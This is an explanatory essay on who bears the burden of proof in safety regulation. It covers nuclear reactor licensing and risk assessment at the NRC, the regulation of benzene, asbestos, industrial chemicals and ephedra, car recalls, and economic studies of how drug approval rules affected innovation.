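Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years (the numbers in this example are invented but plausible). Two diesel generators should start, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor for eight hours, until its batteries run out, but the pump fails 10% of the time. If the pump works, there is a 10% chance that power is still off when the batteries die. If the pump fails, the operators have one hour to restore power and a 50% chance of doing it.

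| After the grid fails | Frequency per year | Times in a million years | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.05 × 0.9975 | 49,875 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump runs, power returns within eight hours | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 101.25 | Safe |
| Diesels fail, pump runs, power stays off | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 11.25 | Damaged |
| Diesels and pump fail, power returns within an hour | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 6.25 | Safe |
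| Diesels and pump fail, power stays off | 0.05 × 0.0025 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 6.25 | Damaged |

Together, the two damaging paths are expected 17.5 times in a million years, or about once in 57,000 years. In a full assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for every starting event they can think of, from burst pipes to earthquakes, and add up the results.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the diesels fail independently. If, one time in ten, whatever disables one diesel also disables the other, as contaminated fuel might, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%. Core damage then becomes nearly three times as frequent, at about 49 times in a million years.

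Though uncertain, this method can estimate accident rates that are too low to establish from operating records. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years of accident-free operation to show that a reactor's core-damage rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. American reactors have together run for roughly 4,500 years since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But engineers can test parts such as diesel generators and pumps thousands of times and combine the results.

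The risk estimate still omits whatever the analysts failed to imagine, but it can show when designers have focused on the wrong dangers. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large assessment of this kind, found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open, and the operators became confused and cut back the emergency cooling.

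### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC adopted *safety goals*. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

or 5 in 10 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The background risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year, which gives a limit of 2 in a million.

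Because deaths are hard to predict, the NRC also uses two simpler benchmarks. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years. A 2007 NRC study checked that the release benchmark was strict enough to satisfy the goal for prompt deaths. If such a release gave each person within a mile a 3% chance of dying, the annual risk would be 0.03 × 1/100,000, or 3 in 10 million.

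In the worked example, grid failures alone would use up about a sixth of the core-damage allowance, or half of it if the diesels can fail together. If each of about 95 American reactors had a core-damage rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the fleet would have one damaged core about once a century. The world's record has been worse than that benchmark, with five large power reactors melting in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. One of the five was at Chernobyl, and its design could not have won an American licence.

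To get a licence, a plant must provide adequate protection in the NRC's judgement and comply with the regulations that the licence depends on. The law does not require it to meet every safety goal, and doing so does not ensure that it complies with those regulations.

### Three routes to a licence

The two-step process is still available under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1956. Part 52, which the agency added in 1989, lets a company settle most safety questions before it builds. The company applies for a *combined licence* to build and run the plant, and can use a site and a standard design the NRC has already approved. The licence specifies inspections and tests, and the results the finished plant must achieve. The NRC must find that the plant has achieved those results before the company can start up the reactor.

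This partly answers Douglas's objection, since the main safety decision comes before most of the spending. It also means opponents have more to prove if they want a hearing on the finished plant. They must make an initial showing that it fails, or will fail, one of the listed criteria and that the failure would compromise adequate protection. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were licensed this way. The company applied in March 2008 and received its licences in February 2012, and the reactors entered commercial service in 2023 and 2024.

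Part 53, an optional alternative to Parts 50 and 52, took effect on 29 April 2026. The older parts suit large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to seek exemptions from rules that made no sense for their designs. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes its own measures of overall risk, subject to the NRC's acceptance, and shows that the plant meets them. Risk assessment was largely a supplement under the older rules, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains, but under Part 53 it helps determine which equipment counts as safety equipment and how much emergency planning a plant needs.

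| | Part 50 (1956) | Part 52 (1989) | Part 53 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Construction permit, then operating licence | Combined licence | Either |
| Main safety finding | After construction | Before construction | Depends on the approvals chosen |
| Main evidence | Prescribed accidents | Prescribed accidents, supplemented by risk assessment | The applicant's own risk analysis, plus design-basis accidents |

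According to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, Part 53 keeps the 25-rem limit for design-basis accidents. For other accidents, applicants need not assume a single equipment failure in every case, but they cannot rely on only one engineered feature, human action or procedure. They may also count on the reactor's inherent characteristics, such as a tendency to shut itself down as it heats up.

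NRC officials expect reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by as much as half, NEI Magazine reported. But Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says the rule doesn't necessarily simplify licensing, because applicants gain flexibility but have to produce and defend more analysis. This may be hardest for applicants with new designs, because failure rates are estimated from operating experience, and there is little data on, for example, how often pumps fail in molten salt.

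### Oklo's missing information

In March 2020 Oklo, a California start-up, applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. The company thought that such a small and simple reactor needed a much shorter application than a conventional plant. The NRC accepted the application for review and then repeatedly asked for more information, especially about how Oklo had identified the worst accident Aurora could suffer and how it had decided which components mattered for safety. The agency found the answers inadequate and in January 2022 denied the application "without prejudice", which left Oklo free to reapply.

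The applicant had to prove safety, so gaps in the application were enough for the NRC to refuse Aurora a licence without finding that the reactor was dangerous. It may well have been safe, since a reactor that size contains far less radioactive material than a large plant.

### After the licence

The NRC normally stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each operating plant. They work there full time, can go almost anywhere without notice, and check equipment, records and the control room. The agency moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the company.

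Even when the NRC suspects a problem, it must decide whether the problem justifies closing the plant. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in metal nozzles on the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, because similar plants had them. They drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of December. The owner resisted, and the NRC let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water.

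The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had informally set itself an unreasonably high burden by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance should have been enough. The regulations hadn't changed, but in practice the burden of persuasion had moved from the company to the regulator.

The regulations put the burden of justifying new requirements on the regulator. Under the *backfit rule*, the NRC normally can't order changes to a licensed plant unless it shows that they would substantially increase safety and be worth the cost. It doesn't have to show this if the changes are needed for adequate protection or to make a plant comply with existing requirements. The rule protects owners who invested in reliance on an approved design from repeated small demands.

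The NRC's response to Fukushima shows how much these exceptions matter. The agency ordered every American plant to prepare portable pumps and generators because it judged that adequate protection required them. Its staff also wanted radiation filters on the emergency vents of 31 reactors whose containments were similar or closely related to those at Fukushima. The benefits the staff could put in dollars were less than the cost, but they argued that other benefits justified the filters. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

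### Faster reviews

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to make its reviews more efficient. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which called for a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations and a decision on any new reactor within 18 months. By May 2026 the NRC had planned 27 sets of new rules, finalised five and proposed another seven.

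One rule from October covers reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) has already authorised and tested. The executive order called for the NRC to review only risks that were new in commercial use. The NRC's final rule lets an applicant cite the earlier authorisation as evidence that a design works. The applicant must still show that it meets the NRC's requirements and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), a reposted agency announcement.

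More such evidence may become available. According to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*, a second executive order created an Energy Department programme to test first-of-a-kind reactors, with the goal of starting three by 4 July 2026. Oklo joined the programme in 2025. A company that struggled to analyse its reactor on paper could return to the NRC with measurements from a real one. These would be good evidence of how the reactor behaves in ordinary operation and in deliberate tests, but a few months without an accident would provide almost no evidence about accidents expected once in 10,000 years.

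Other rules change who examines an application and when. Contested hearings used to wait until the NRC staff had finished their technical review. They will now start as soon as practicable after the agency accepts an objection for hearing, and most should finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Applicants must meet the same standards as before, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the advisory committee that had hesitated over Fermi 1. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on safety-significant questions, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, which would presumably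 still include a reactor like Fermi 1.

In July, the NRC (2026) proposed a larger package that would let companies begin some site work under a general licence as soon as the agency accepts an application for review. The package, just over 550 pages long, could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Existing rules already allow some early work with specific permission. The applicant bears all the risk, and officials in a contested hearing must ignore what it has spent. Brennan gave Douglas much the same answer in 1961. Letting companies build more before the decision makes the system more dependent on officials being able to ignore that work.

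Reviews were getting faster before most of these rules existed. The NRC took about three and a half years to review NuScale's first design but less than two to approve a more powerful version in May 2025, partly because the staff already knew the basic design. TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. NRC staff finished their safety review in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application and ahead of a 27-month schedule. The commissioners authorised the construction permit in March 2026. TerraPower chose the two-step route, so it must still win an operating licence.

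If the NRC misses its 18-month deadline, a reactor still can't run without a positive safety finding, whereas the 1938 drug law made approval the default after 60 days. NRC reviewers who lack information as the deadline approaches can refuse the application, as they did with Oklo's, or decide that weaker evidence gives them reasonable assurance. Because no numerical standard binds the reviewers, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a faster approval came from a more efficient review or a less demanding one.

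## What happens when the regulator must prove harm?

Regulators refused Oklo a licence because information was missing. Under American law, most other products stay on the market when information is missing, until an agency can show that they do harm. Benzene, asbestos and the herbal stimulant ephedra all stayed in use under such laws while agencies gathered proof.

### Benzene at ten parts per million

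Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol, and in the 1970s more than a million Americans breathed small amounts of it at work. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited workplace exposure to 10 parts per million of air. Studies soon showed that benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, and in 1978 the agency cut the limit to 1 part per million.

OSHA had little evidence about the effects of benzene at 10 parts per million. One study had found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, where about 1.4 would have been expected. The researchers first reported exposures of 15 parts per million or less, but old surveys of one plant showed levels well over 100. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens. It presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit industry could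 feasibly meet.

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He noted that Congress had made companies prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in this one. He left the agency to decide which risks were significant, but suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly was not and that a one-in-a-thousand chance might be. Only two justices joined him on the standard of proof, but a fourth justice agreed that OSHA had no power to put the burden on industry.

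Stevens worried that OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little benefit, because workplaces contained thousands of suspected carcinogens. He thought the agency could meet its burden of proof without waiting for deaths. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit to check whether the limit was low enough. Justice Marshall, dissenting, objected that the ruling placed the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

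A direct measurement of a one-in-a-thousand risk would have been nearly impossible. About 7 in 1,000 Americans die of leukaemia anyway. If researchers followed *N* thousand exposed workers until they died, benzene would add about *N* deaths to the 7*N* they expected, and luck alone would typically move the total by about √(7*N*). To stand out at the usual 5% threshold, the extra deaths must exceed 1.645 times that amount:

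*N* ≥ 1.645 × √(7*N*), so *N* ≥ 1.645² × 7 ≈ 19

The study would need 19,000 workers, would take most of a lifetime, and would still have only an even chance of detecting the risk.

OSHA therefore had to extrapolate from higher exposures. An industry witness had done so and predicted at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA calculated that a career spent at 10 parts per million carried a risk of about 95 in 1,000. The figures differ partly because most workers already breathed much less than that. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million, and this time it lasted.

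The agency took nine years to meet its burden of proof. Nicholson and Landrigan, two specialists in occupational disease, estimated in 1989 that exposures above the lower limit during those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths. Workers in cottonseed mills never got a stricter limit. In 1985 OSHA found too little evidence of significant risk to tighten the dust limits there, although, according to a Justice Department brief, every medical expert had recommended health checks for the workers.

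### Industrial chemicals and the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals, from solvents to flame retardants. Manufacturers were already selling about 62,000 of these chemicals and could keep selling them without a review. The act never required the EPA to review them all, as Bergeson and Engler (2026) explain in *TSCA Chemical Safety*.

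A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, but it didn't have to test the chemical first. Companies generally didn't test voluntarily, according to a 2005 report by the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. EPA scientists predicted toxicity by comparing each new chemical with similar molecules. If the agency took no action within the review period, the company could go ahead, much as a drug maker could under the 1938 act.

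The EPA could order tests, but it generally needed evidence of possible risk or widespread exposure first, and tests were often the only way to get evidence of risk. EDF, an environmental group, called this a catch-22. The GAO found that by 2006 the agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

Asbestos should have been easier to regulate, because scientists had already shown that breathing its fibres causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering new rules, reviewed more than 100 studies, proposed a ban in 1986 and issued it in 1989. The ban would have phased out nearly all uses over about seven years.

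In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act told the EPA to protect people adequately by "the least burdensome requirements". The court read this as ranking the agency's options by burden, with warning labels near the bottom and a ban at the top. Before imposing a ban, the EPA had to estimate the costs and benefits of each less burdensome option and show that none would protect people adequately. The EPA had compared a ban only with the existing rules, and had dismissed labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating what they would achieve.

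The EPA's estimates of costs and benefits also weakened its case. It expected the asbestos ban as a whole to save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But nearly three-quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent came from brakes and similar products. It expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and the ban on shingles to save a third of a life for at least $23 million in total. These estimates stopped at the year 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear. The judges objected that the EPA had counted only 13 years of benefits and then used the uncounted later benefits to justify almost any cost.

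The judges also faulted the EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes. Engineers hired by the agency had warned that other brake materials might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos, and making plastic pipe exposes workers to another carcinogen. The court didn't require the EPA to test every substitute, but it did require the agency to weigh credible evidence of danger once somebody supplied it. This was fair, because unsafe brakes could kill more people than the ban saved from cancer. The EPA had promised to consider an exemption for any company that couldn't find a substitute, but the court gave this little weight because the company would have had to persuade the agency to grant it.

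The decision left the ban in force only for new uses and for products that nobody still made. Over the next 25 years the EPA completed no other ban under that part of the act. People still disagree about how much the law is to blame. Nakayama (1992), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, disputes the claim that the ruling proved the act inadequate. Rothschild (2024) points to years of delay and to interference by the White House budget office, which fought the EPA over how to count costs and benefits. The burden of proof could still matter under either explanation, because a weak or slow case defeats an agency only if the agency has to prove harm.

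### Chemicals after 2016

Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. A company can now start making a new chemical only after the EPA has made a finding about its risk. If the agency lacks the information to judge, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it has enough. Production can no longer begin just because the EPA missed its deadline. The company still doesn't have to supply a standard set of tests, so the EPA isn't guaranteed the data it needs to judge the risk.

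The EPA can now order tests of existing chemicals without first finding a risk. It must review these chemicals by set deadlines and decide, without considering cost, whether their risks are unreasonable. It considers cost when it chooses a restriction, but it no longer has to prove that it chose the least burdensome one.

The EPA's reviews of new chemicals have become slow. The law allows 90 days, but federal auditors reported in 2023 that the agency usually met that deadline less than 10% of the time. Approvals also attract lawsuits. In August 2026, two campaign groups challenged the approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

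The EPA also still has to prove its case against existing chemicals. Methylene chloride is a solvent whose vapour has killed dozens of people, many of them while stripping paint. In 2020 the agency found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses, and in 2024 it issued a rule restricting the chemical. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the rule and the finding of risk behind it. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence.

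This act requires the EPA to supply "substantial evidence" in the ordinary legal sense, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. The drug law uses the same term for the evidence a company must supply. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) concludes that the EPA cannot play down or dismiss information in its files without a robust justification. That gives companies a reason to submit studies that count against a finding of harm.

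In March 2024, 45 years after its first notice on asbestos, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, with phase-outs lasting up to 12 years. In 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban but dropped the idea within weeks, as E&E News' *EPA upholds Biden-era asbestos ban* reported. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. This time the ban survived because its opponents hadn't met their own burden of proof, and the judges didn't consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough.

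### "No data, no market"

REACH, the chemicals law that took effect in the European Union in 2007, requires a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply data on its hazards. Larger volumes require more data. This rule, known as "no data, no market", applied to existing chemicals as well as new ones, with a final deadline of 2018 for existing ones. In the United States at the time, a company had to produce data on an existing chemical only if the EPA first issued a rule requiring it, according to a 2007 GAO comparison.

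Registration, unlike approval, gives the company only the burden of production. European authorities still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict most substances. The company bears the burden of persuasion only for a list of especially dangerous substances, such as certain carcinogens. To use one of these, it must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

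When companies must supply data, someone also has to check it. In 2018 German government scientists examined registrations for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes and found that about a third broke at least one data requirement, but the companies had put these chemicals on the market anyway.

### Ephedra

Companies must prove to the FDA that their drugs are safe, but for dietary supplements the FDA must prove harm. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 requires companies to notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a supplement only if it contains a new ingredient, so they could keep selling existing ingredients without notice. One of these existing ingredients was ephedra, a plant containing the stimulant ephedrine, which millions of Americans took to lose weight or exercise harder.

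| | Drug | Dietary supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Trials and FDA approval | No approval, and notice only for new ingredients |
| Evidence that it works | The FDA must accept it | The company keeps its own support for its claims |
| Inconclusive evidence of safety | No sale | Sale |
| Removal from the market | The company must show that approval is still justified | The FDA must show a significant or unreasonable risk |

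The 1994 act puts the burden of proof on the government for every element of its case and requires courts to decide the question afresh instead of deferring to the agency. Between December 1993 and September 1995, Texas officials received about 500 reports of people who had fallen ill after taking products containing ephedrine, and eight of those people died. By 1997 the FDA had more than 800 reports and proposed dose limits and warnings. Congress's auditors agreed that the reports justified concern but questioned the evidence for the particular dose limits, and the FDA withdrew the limits in 2000.

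Reports like these are weak evidence because heart attacks and strokes are common, nobody knew exactly how many people took ephedra, and many victims never reported anything. Companies did not have to pass complaints on to the FDA. Metabolife, the best-known seller, told the FDA that it knew of no serious cases, but in 2002 it handed over records of more than 14,000 complaints.

In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. That month the research institute RAND published a government-commissioned review. In the trials it covered, people taking ephedra or ephedrine lost about two pounds a month more than people taking a placebo, but they were two to three times as likely to have palpitations, stomach trouble or psychiatric symptoms. The trials were too small to rule out a serious harm affecting fewer than about 1 user in 1,000. The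 FDA banned ephedra supplements in February 2004, and the ban took effect in April.

Nutraceutical, a supplement company in Utah, sued. In 2005 a federal judge ruled that the FDA hadn't proved a risk at daily doses of 10 milligrams or less. The judge also held that the agency was wrong to weigh risks against benefits, because this in effect made companies prove that their products did some good. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2006, reasoning that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what people gain by taking it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

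The FDA won largely because ephedra did so little good that modest evidence of danger was enough. A supplement with the same risks and a larger benefit would have been harder to remove. Even so, ephedra stayed on sale for about ten years after the first Texas reports, whereas Frances Kelsey kept the drug thalidomide off the market because of gaps in the data. Since late 2007, supplement companies have had to send the FDA any report of serious harm they receive.

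Drug-style rules would probably have driven many harmless products off the market, because few companies could recover the cost of large trials on a vitamin or herb that any competitor can sell.

### Cars, recalls and lawsuits

A system that lets companies sell without prior approval can work well, and cars are probably the best example. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards with objective tests, such as driving a car into a barrier at a given speed and measuring the forces on a dummy. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply and start selling them. NHTSA then buys some of the cars and tests them itself.

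If a car breaks a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and repair it free. The regulator can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, but it must be ready to prove the defect in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court said this meant showing a significant number of failures. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. Better roads, seat-belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed, but the record gives little reason to think that every new car model needs a licence.

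Recalls can still come late. In February 2014, General Motors began recalling 2.6 million small cars whose ignition switches could slip, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its engineers had known about the slipping for about a decade. In 2007 and 2010, NHTSA staff had looked at reports of failed airbags but saw no trend that justified an investigation. A lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, exposed the defect. Their expert took switches apart and found that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

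Lawsuits can uncover evidence that a regulator lacks, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. They can also change what companies sell. American use of asbestos fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to 55,000 in 1989 and a few hundred by the early 2020s. Workplace rules and bad publicity contributed, but the fear of lawsuits probably reduced use more than the EPA's failed ban did. In *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, the workers' compensation lawyer Gelman (2026) traces the flood of cases to a 1973 decision in favour of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker.

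Insurers have a reason to look for danger because they pay for much of the damage. In 1918 a statistician at the insurer Prudential reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. Insurers also pay for crash tests that are tougher than the government's, and manufacturers redesign cars to pass them. But an insurer can protect itself by refusing cover, which doesn't protect people already working with asbestos.

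Courts usually act only after someone is ill. Gelman notes that neither the federal judges in the asbestos case nor the workers' compensation system treats a higher risk of disease as an injury. By the time people are ill, the company may have no money left. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims, costing companies and insurers about $70 billion. The claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar, and most of the rest went to legal costs.

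### When acting after sale works

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful only if they expect to be caught and can afford to pay. Recalls and bans depend on similar conditions. The harm must be visible soon enough for someone to act, and traceable to the product. It must be limited enough that the damage done in the meantime is bearable and the company can pay for it. Removing the product must at least stop further harm.

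| | Visible | Traceable | Limited | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car defects | Yes, in crashes | Usually, from the wreck | Usually, to one crash at a time | Repair prevents further crashes |
| Ephedra | Partly, among ordinary heart attacks and strokes | Partly, since users knew what they took | To users | New cases largely stop when use stops |
| Benzene | No, leukaemia takes years | Rarely in any one patient | To exposed people | Partly, since cases can appear after exposure ends |
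| Asbestos | No, cancers take decades | Yes for mesothelioma, less so for lung cancer | No | No, fibres stay in lungs and buildings |

Asbestos shows why a product needs to meet more than one of these conditions. Mesothelioma has few other causes, so victims could win in court, but the disease appears so late that winning couldn't protect people who had already breathed the fibres. Thalidomide's effects were unusual and appeared within months, but withdrawing the drug could not reverse them.

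Governments can improve some of these conditions without requiring approval. Mandatory reporting makes harm more visible, and registration makes a product easier to trace and recall. Manufacturers can use a car's identification number to find its current owner, but American owners still leave more than a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired.

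## Has the applicant burden been worth its cost?

Making companies prove safety first can keep good products off the market or delay them. Economists have measured this effect mostly for drugs, because American drug law became much stricter all at once in 1962.

### Fewer new drugs

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* how much of the fall came from the 1962 amendments, which made companies prove that drugs work and ended approval by default.

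Peltzman, an economist, used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. From this relationship, he projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and he attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

He valued the missing drugs by what patients would have paid for them above their price. Each year's missing drugs would have been worth $42 million annually, and he assumed that this benefit would have lasted indefinitely. At a 10% discount rate, that comes to

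$42 million / 0.10 = $420 million

He weighed this against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if sellers had been fooling people before 1962, sales of the newer drugs would have dropped within four years, as doctors learned from experience. Sales hardly dropped, so he estimated that before 1962 patients had wasted only $0.4 million on each year's new drugs combined in their first year on sale. After adjustments, he put the amendments' net cost to patients at $330 million to $400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

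Peltzman's forecast relied on 15 annual observations and did not account for how hard new drugs were to discover. New drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, and his model predicted a recovery that did not happen. His article also left out any safety benefits.

Peltzman's test for waste is even less convincing. People often get better without treatment, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for decades, which is why doctors need controlled trials. When the FDA reviewed drugs from before 1962, it found nearly a third of the products ineffective. The review included combinations and copies, whereas Peltzman counted only new chemicals, but that difference probably doesn't explain why he found almost no waste.

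### Britain and the "drug lag"

Other things could have slowed innovation in the 1960s. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies, safety testing was becoming more sophisticated, and researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. All of these should have affected Britain too, where companies didn't have to prove effectiveness until 1971.

The pharmacologist William Wardell found that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Critics called this the *drug lag*. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared how many new drugs each country's laboratories produced per million dollars of research.

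| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9 |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8 |

If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, regulation explains the remaining factor of 5.9/2.8, or about 2.1. The paper's statistical models, which used more years of data, gave 1.8 to 2.3. Stricter rules therefore roughly doubled the cost of each new drug, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

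This comparison is better evidence than Peltzman's forecast, though it includes only two years of British data from before 1962. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in America. Both facts would make the comparison understate the effect of regulation. British productivity then fell by more than half in the early 1970s, when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness.

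Delaying a drug's approval doesn't always harm patients. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged the eyes and abdominal lining of some patients. But later trials showed that other drugs of the same type prevent deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell may have been right that a drug of this type could save many lives, even if practolol was the wrong choice.

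### What a new drug costs

Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing a drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. In 2025 researchers at RAND studied 38 recent drugs and estimated a median direct cost of $150 million. The median rose to $708 million when they included failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. The mean was higher, at $1.3 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

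In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. That drop alone would have more than tripled the cost per successful drug, even if the cost of testing each candidate had stayed the same. Some of the failed drugs were good, but many were useless or dangerous ones that the trials were supposed to stop.

None of these totals measures the cost of regulation, since companies would run some trials anyway to convince doctors and insurers and to defend themselves in court. Large companies can also bear the extra cost more easily. Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinationals.

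### Paying for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines in return. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Companies still had to prove the same things, so the reform gives a rough measure of the harm caused by the waiting alone.

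Philipson and Sun, two economists, estimated that faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, and that any loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the cost. The FDA removed some of the approval system's harm by hiring staff, without asking for less evidence.

Deadlines may also have caused problems. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA then found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near deadlines were withdrawn or given the FDA's strongest warning because of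 severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified warnings could change the result.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and found that the odds of a safety withdrawal were about seven times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data, controlled for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither side was disinterested. Nardinelli, for example, was an FDA economist. Reviewers may also take until the deadline because they have doubts about a drug, in which case the deadline doesn't cause the danger.

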